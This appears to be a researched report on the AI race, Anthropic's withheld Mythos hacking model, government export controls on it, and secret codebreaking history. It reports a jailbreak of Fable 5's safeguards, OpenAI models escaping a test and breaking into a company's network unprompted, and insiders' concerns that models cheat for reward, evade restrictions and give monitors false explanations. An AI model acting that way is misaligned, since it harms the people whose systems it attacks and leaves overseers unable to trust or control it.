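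In its submission that month, Anthropic predicted that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Based on that forecast, it asked for tighter export controls on chips, government tests of models for national security risks, and better security at AI laboratories. It also asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power "dedicated to the AI industry by 2027", roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

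OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to make it easier for private companies to build the technology, and neither asked the government to build AGI itself. Some of their requests also served their own interests. OpenAI faced expensive copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors, and both companies needed electricity. Anthropic's requests for testing are harder to explain as self-interest, since the tests would apply to its own models, although a company that already tests carefully would find them less of a burden.

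In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which gave both companies some of what they had asked for. The plan included faster permits for data centres and power lines. Under it, federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI funding, evaluate frontier models, and strengthen enforcement of chip controls. The plan did not adopt OpenAI's position on copyright, though Trump supported that position in a speech the same day.

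The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, and use them to train AI for scientific research. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. The mission aims to speed up science, and the companies keep their own models, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the government to take charge of superintelligence.

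Politicians have also used the race to argue against new laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Trump made a similar argument, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). By then the developers' own argument about the race had become so useful to others that the developers could not easily withdraw it.

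### Stargate and the funding rounds

The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. The partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI said the venture would "secure American leadership in AI". Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, replied that the partners did not have the money.

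Musk had a point about the first $100 billion. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Stargate venture had not completed a single data-centre deal and now hoped to build one small data centre by the end of the year. In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites and said that their plans came to more than $400 billion over three years. Much of that planned investment depended on money that OpenAI still had to earn or borrow. The partners have published more about their plans than about their spending, so it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion has been spent on buildings and chips. Builders had already started work at the main site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, before Stargate was announced. Soviet ministries had also included existing projects in their 1985 response to Reagan's missile shield.

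Investors did provide very large sums to the companies themselves. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a round it announced in March 2025, and another $122 billion in March 2026. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and, thezvi notes, still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. The money is mostly for future computing, much of which Anthropic must pay for whether it uses it or not.

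It is hard to tell how much of this money came from belief in a national contest. By 2026, investors had a simpler reason to buy, which was Anthropic's revenue growth. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The contest probably mattered more for obtaining things money alone could not buy, such as permits, electricity and a president willing to host the announcement.

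### The share offerings

OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering in June 2026. On September 12, Altman told Fortune that the offering would not take place that year, which delayed it until at least 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the work still to do on safety. He also said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade".

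The delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She also said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI had little need for money from an IPO that autumn.

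Anthropic published its prospectus in October. In it, Amodei and the other founders wrote that authoritarian governments may use AI to build surveillance states and "make themselves much more difficult to dislodge". They promised to work with "free societies" as a counterweight, and said Anthropic's government customers already used its models in areas including intelligence collection. The claim that autocrats might use AI to keep power at home is much easier to defend than Amodei's September warning that China could come to dominate democracies militarily.

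The prospectus was also more cautious in tone than Amodei's essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its aim of benefiting humanity its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times. But it also warned that it could not assure anyone that the benefits would follow, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes. The difference shows which statements the company was willing to make when investors could sue over them. It does not show that Amodei disbelieves his essays, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously.

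The prospectus also describes China as a business problem, because Anthropic depends on chips made in Taiwan and tensions with China could interrupt the supply. The company worries most about competition from rival companies. According to thezvi, it told investors that it would lose to them if it failed to automate AI research. That expectation would give it a commercial motive to hurry as well as a patriotic one.

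Some of the boldest financial claims came from people who were not liable for the prospectus. Aschenbrenner, whose fund owned a large stake in Anthropic, called the company "shockingly cheap" in a letter to his investors. In his more optimistic scenario, its sales would reach an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. IBTimes UK cites analysts who expected revenue of $130 billion for that year. Aschenbrenner's figure is an annual rate at year-end, while the analysts' figure covers the whole year, but this difference explains only part of the gap.

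Amodei made his firmest safety promise on November 19, the day trading began, after investors had already bought the new shares. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. In its prospectus, the company had made slowing down depend on the rest of the industry. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, and briefly fell below it the following week.

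### Is the claim a sales pitch?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, regulation slows developers down, and the extra speed adds more to national security than losing oversight takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false, and that people keep making them because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories.

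Abiri notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But if AI spreads that fast, one country's safety rules will not keep dangerous abilities out of the world for long unless other countries adopt similar rules. His evidence that regulation does little harm comes largely from studies of environmental rules, which have found small effects on competitiveness and some useful innovation. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker can keep selling its old model while it designs a cleaner one, whereas an AI developer that waits months for approval may lose much of the short period in which its model is the best.

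Abiri's case on the third assumption is his strongest. A government that drops its safety rules to go faster may face more cyberattacks, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems nobody can control. Since its rivals can make the same choice, all of them end up less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". Abiri borrows this sequence of dangers from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, so he does not think everything the developers say is salesmanship. Anthropic's request for mandatory tests shows that belief in a race does not have to lead to deregulation.

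*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises a product soon and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague later date. Nobody can check such a promise, so investors can go on believing it. The paper lists several uncertainties that help sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, when it will come, what it will be used for, and how it will affect relations between states. It argues that venture capitalists benefit because they make their money by betting on things that do not exist yet, and that they can present their bets as a moral duty if the future of humanity seems to depend on them.

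Belsunces Gonçalves's theory describes some claims about AGI well, but it is based on selected statements by people in the industry and does not compare claims that came true with claims that did not. Aschenbrenner's forecasts also fit the theory badly, because he named years, and anyone can check in 2028 whether he was right about AGI and the government project.

The developers' defenders reply that the leading figures held these views before they had anything to sell. In a passage that Contrary Research quotes, Amodei recalls that he and some colleagues at OpenAI already believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that safety needed separate work. They left to found Anthropic because of those beliefs. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. These statements are good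 evidence of sincerity about the power and danger of AI, but weaker evidence of sincerity about the contest with China, which neither mentions. The defenders' argument is also weaker for Aschenbrenner, who published his essay while setting up his fund.

Warnings can also cost a company money. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, and a company's own warnings are obvious evidence of what it knew. The calls in September to slow down also made investors worry about AI shares just before Anthropic needed to sell some. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the developers to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they would face huge claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He is probably right that they think about this, but a company would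 fear such claims only if it believed its models could do that much harm.

The best reply to the charge of hype is that the technology has improved very quickly. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI in 2025 as lacking technical feasibility, and progress since then has made that much harder to defend. Customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month for a real product. This reply does not answer Abiri, whose argument assumes that AI will be powerful. He objects to the idea that a country becomes safer by dropping its rules to build powerful AI first.

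## Claude Mythos: a model withheld from the public, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it thought was too good at breaking into software to release to the public. The company gave about fifty organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from the model's successors, then lifted the ban eighteen days later. British government testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview, but they could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. It would have to do so to give one state a decisive advantage over another.

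### GPT-2, 2019

Several of Anthropic's founders were working at OpenAI when it made a similar decision seven years earlier. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019).

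Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this "staged release" and explains that the gaps left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. The full model, released in November 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the first version.

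OpenAI published its findings the same day. In a Cornell University study, people had rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size and 6.07 for one a quarter of its size, so withholding the full model prevented very little. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Other developers had already released larger models.

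Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the original concern overblown. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought at the time that the delay had achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wanted to set a precedent because he thought researchers would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous work, and somebody had to create them. Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic.

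### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Any competitor that built a model with equal skill could therefore expect to get the same ability, and Anthropic predicted that others would soon have it.

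Anthropic gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all of the flaws before the announcement, so outsiders could examine the fixes and judge for themselves.

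For many of the flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document describing the flaw. Changing one letter of the document changes the string completely, and nobody can work out the document from the string. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that description in April. This eases the trade-off between concealing and revealing flaws, because the company can commit to a claim without helping attackers. The hash does not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help.

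Anthropic named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The company promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated.

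Anthropic restricted the model for safety, to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. But it added that such abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". That is a separate argument, and the repairs do not support it, because repairing a flaw in Linux protects Chinese companies' servers as well as American ones.

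On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, trained to be more permissive with security work. OpenAI was opening its access programme to thousands of individuals whose identity it had verified and to hundreds of security teams. It was much less selective than Anthropic, though its model was probably also less capable.

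### The British tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had been testing the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

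Real attacks involve many such steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

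The tests were easier than a real attack. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it was inside the network, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

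In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially beat the faster trend. Anthropic's model was better, but a competitor had come fairly close within about a month.

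### A blacklisted supplier

The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when Mythos appeared. Their $200 million contract of July 2025 had ruled out both uses, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

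In April the Pentagon was still arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. That month two unnamed sources said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview (Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). The agency did not comment. Some civilian agencies asked whether they could use the model too, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

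By the end of April the White House was considering an executive action that might settle the dispute. But Hegseth remained hostile, telling Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, explained the contradiction by telling Axios that the Pentagon had in effect made policy for the whole administration through one contract, and that other agencies did not want to be bound by its failed negotiation.

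Meanwhile Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed this, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason was security. The other was that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint".

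If the officials were right about the shortage, every new company would have left less computing power for government users such as the NSA. Officials who worry about theft want fewer people to have the model, while those who worry about capacity want the government to be served first, even if private companies have to wait to repair their software.

Anthropic got its expansion five weeks later. On June 2, after weeks of discussion with the government, it announced about 150 new partner organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing before release.

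### Senator Warner's account

*Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, announced the committee's June 11 hearing, "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". At the hearing, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. Citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, he said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

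Warner was describing an exercise in which the government used the model to test its own networks, but after The Economist quoted the remark, social media users claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

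An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

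Finding a weakness in a classified network within hours would still be remarkable, and would go beyond what the British tests could establish. But only people with security clearances can check the claim. The public has only Senator Warner's recollection of what a general told him and an anonymous official's less dramatic account. Warner had a legitimate reason to choose the more striking version, since he wanted the Senate to act.

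### The June restrictions

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models were now subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The United States had previously applied such controls to AI hardware, but never directly to a model. The ban covered Anthropic employees who were not citizens, Fortune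 (2026) reported. Britain had similarly kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee that examined their proposal for a bomb because they were foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way round the safeguards. The official also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had not agreed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said that it had tested the safeguards with the government before the launch, and that the weakness was too narrow to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

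Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's main computing suppliers. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the ban did not prevent foreign attackers from obtaining anything in Amazon's report, because they could have used Kimi.

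The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This second reason explains the ban better. It resembles Anthropic's own safety argument in April, but it concerned only one country's systems, and the order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic would have been able to serve any American customer, but not the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview.

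A developer that withholds a model for safety has to decide who can be trusted with it, and can relax its restrictions once the flaws are repaired or the safeguards work. A government that wants an advantage will exclude foreigners however trustworthy they are, and will want to keep excluding them until rivals have something as good. It may also prefer that some flaws stay unrepaired. An intelligence agency that wants to get into a rival's networks needs the kind of flaw that Glasswing partners were trying to eliminate, and a repair in widely used software can close off a way in.

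On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The executive order of June 2 had made testing voluntary, but the government had since shown Anthropic that it could restrict a model that alarmed it.

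In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, though Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had decided on its own to restrict Mythos in April, but by the end of June the government expected a say over any model of comparable power.

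### Reactions from those without access

More than a hundred security experts, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the June ban. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many in the group regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They thought taking good tools away from defenders could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The experts wanted the tools back, so they had some reason to play down the danger, but they also knew from their own work what the alternatives could do.

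Investors objected mainly to the unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that companies might game any benchmarks the government used to set the rules.

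British intelligence had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, but the ban ended the institute's access to the new models in June. In August, five Democratic senators warned that allies might doubt whether American systems would be available when they needed them. Senator Mark Warner's office published their letter as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Foreign customers could turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and can't be switched off by American officials.

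The senators offered two pieces of evidence. The first was that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June ban, which is suggestive at best because one company's shares can rise for many reasons. The second is more telling. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without any instruction to do so. When that company investigated the attack, safeguards meant to stop attackers made American models refuse so many of its requests that it had to use a Chinese one.

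### Was it marketing?

Sacks compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. The company's founders had a history of warnings, and GPT-2 had turned out to be fairly harmless. But the boy's last warning in the fable is true, and by 2026 there were better ways to check a warning than by judging the credibility of the people who gave it.

The evidence for Anthropic's central claim is good. Software maintainers repaired the flaws in its examples, which strongly suggests that the flaws were real. The British institute, which had no commercial interest in the model, found it clearly better than its predecessors. The figure of 10,000 serious flaws is less well supported, because it comes from partners through Anthropic, and a flaw that looks critical can be hard to exploit in practice. The case that GPT-2 was dangerous had depended on guesses about how people would react to fluent text, whereas outsiders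 could check at least some of the harm that Mythos might have done.

Restricting the model also cost Anthropic money, because it had no model of this class on general sale for nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out. The size of the loss is uncertain. The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's prices, so providing them cost the company less. If the White House was right that Anthropic was short of computing power, the company could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos anyway, so it lost fewer sales. Users also complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, and some customers disliked that Anthropic began keeping their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

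Anthropic gained a good deal in return. Some of the world's largest companies tried its best model and could become paying customers. Officials who had been trying to remove its products from the government began negotiating to get them. Anthropic also put itself in a useful position by inviting other developers to join it in setting security standards for the industry. Sacks worried about this kind of influence. According to Axios, he had kept compulsory licensing out of the June executive order because he thought the biggest laboratories would end up controlling the regulator.

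The announcement was good publicity, and it was also largely true. Anthropic let outsiders test the model, which a company with a weak claim would have reason to avoid. It also released a version to the public once it had safeguards it trusted, as it had said in April that it hoped to do. But it never substantiated the claim of a decisive lead. Mythos was better than other models at a task that several of them could already do, and its competitors were improving quickly.

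### Models that stay inside the company

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public, but that month it said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). By October Anthropic had turned its own restrictions into a regular programme in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

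Anthropic's August report also described "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. But employees were using it heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company can therefore benefit from a model it never sells, and if that model helps build the next one, the company may move further ahead of what the public can see.

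On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their concerns. One is that advanced models, which are rewarded in training for passing tests, can learn to get the reward by cheating or by getting round their restrictions. The other is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and some produce false explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. The employees were worried about powerful systems. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of the company's unreleased models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

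These employees feared what the models might do themselves, whereas the worry behind Project Glasswing in April had been what attackers would do with Mythos. A model kept inside the company can still deceive its developers or misuse the computers it works on. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged this, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

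The companies are considering a middle course, in which customers would get a model's abilities through specialised products for business, science or mathematics without using the whole model directly (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). That would limit misuse by customers but do little about a model that deceives its own developers.

The report is hard to explain as marketing. The employees spoke anonymously, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. In early trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, though other news may have contributed. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Until they testify, or the companies let outside evaluators publish their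 findings, the public can rely only on unnamed insiders' accounts of models it cannot use.

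## Codebreaking discoveries kept secret, from the 1970s to December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the details to the US government and told the public very little. In the 1970s IBM had likewise kept a powerful codebreaking method secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). British codebreakers also invented a new kind of encryption that decade and kept it secret until 1997, but outsiders rediscovered both the method and the encryption.

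### Why codebreakers keep secrets

Codebreaking is an extreme case of the conceal-or-reveal trade-off, because a single announcement can destroy most of the value of having broken a cipher. A government can read an enemy's messages only until the enemy finds out and changes the cipher. Germany kept using its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War because its commanders did not know that Britain was reading much of the traffic. The F-117, by contrast, was still hard to see on radar after the Soviet Union learned that it existed.

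Keeping a codebreaking discovery secret now carries a risk that it did not carry in 1940. Britain and Germany used different machines, so British silence about Enigma did not endanger British messages. Today banks, companies and private citizens in most countries rely on the same few published methods of encryption. An agency that finds a weakness in one of them and says nothing leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA has to weigh that risk against the intelligence it could gain, because it breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's most sensitive networks.

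### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–1994

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could share. IBM designed one, the NSA examined it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The bureau published the full cipher, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the most important part, eight substitution tables called S-boxes.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines the data with part of the key and then uses the S-boxes to replace groups of bits with other groups. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the victim to encrypt many pairs of messages, P and P′, that differ in chosen places. Combining both messages with the same key K leaves the difference between them unchanged:

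(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′

Here ⊕ compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The unknown key cancels out, so only the S-boxes can make the difference hard to predict. If they do this unevenly, some differences come out more often than by chance, and the attacker can use them to work out the key.

IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose S-boxes that resisted it. According to Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001), the NSA asked them to keep the method secret. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries".

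By then the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had rediscovered the technique and had begun publishing it in 1990. The best pattern they found for DES survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. To attack the whole cipher, it has to survive six such steps in a row, which happens with probability

(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1/2⁴⁷

An attacker would therefore need the victim to encrypt about 140 trillion chosen blocks, which is impractical. With randomly chosen S-boxes, the attack would usually be much easier. FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT published in 1987, was very weak against the same technique, and its designers might have avoided this weakness if IBM had published the technique.

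The secrecy also made a sound design look suspicious. Critics feared that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, but judging them required knowledge that IBM and the NSA had kept secret, and IBM could not answer the critics without revealing the technique. Critics also complained, correctly, that the key was too short, which anyone could judge by counting the possible keys. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another on a machine that cost less than $250,000.

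### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1970–1997

DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people have to share a key before they can exchange encrypted messages. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares this to having to meet every phone contact in person before the first call. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

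James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. He could not find suitable mathematics for it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found some in November 1973. His method was nearly the same as the one now called RSA, in which the recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the result, N, together with a number e. The sender turns a message m into

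c = mᵉ mod N

which is the remainder after dividing mᵉ by N. The recipient recovers m by raising c to a private power d and taking the remainder again. With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. The message 4 becomes 31, since 4³ is 64, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4. To calculate d, an attacker needs p and q. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way to split a number of more than 600 digits made from two well-chosen primes.

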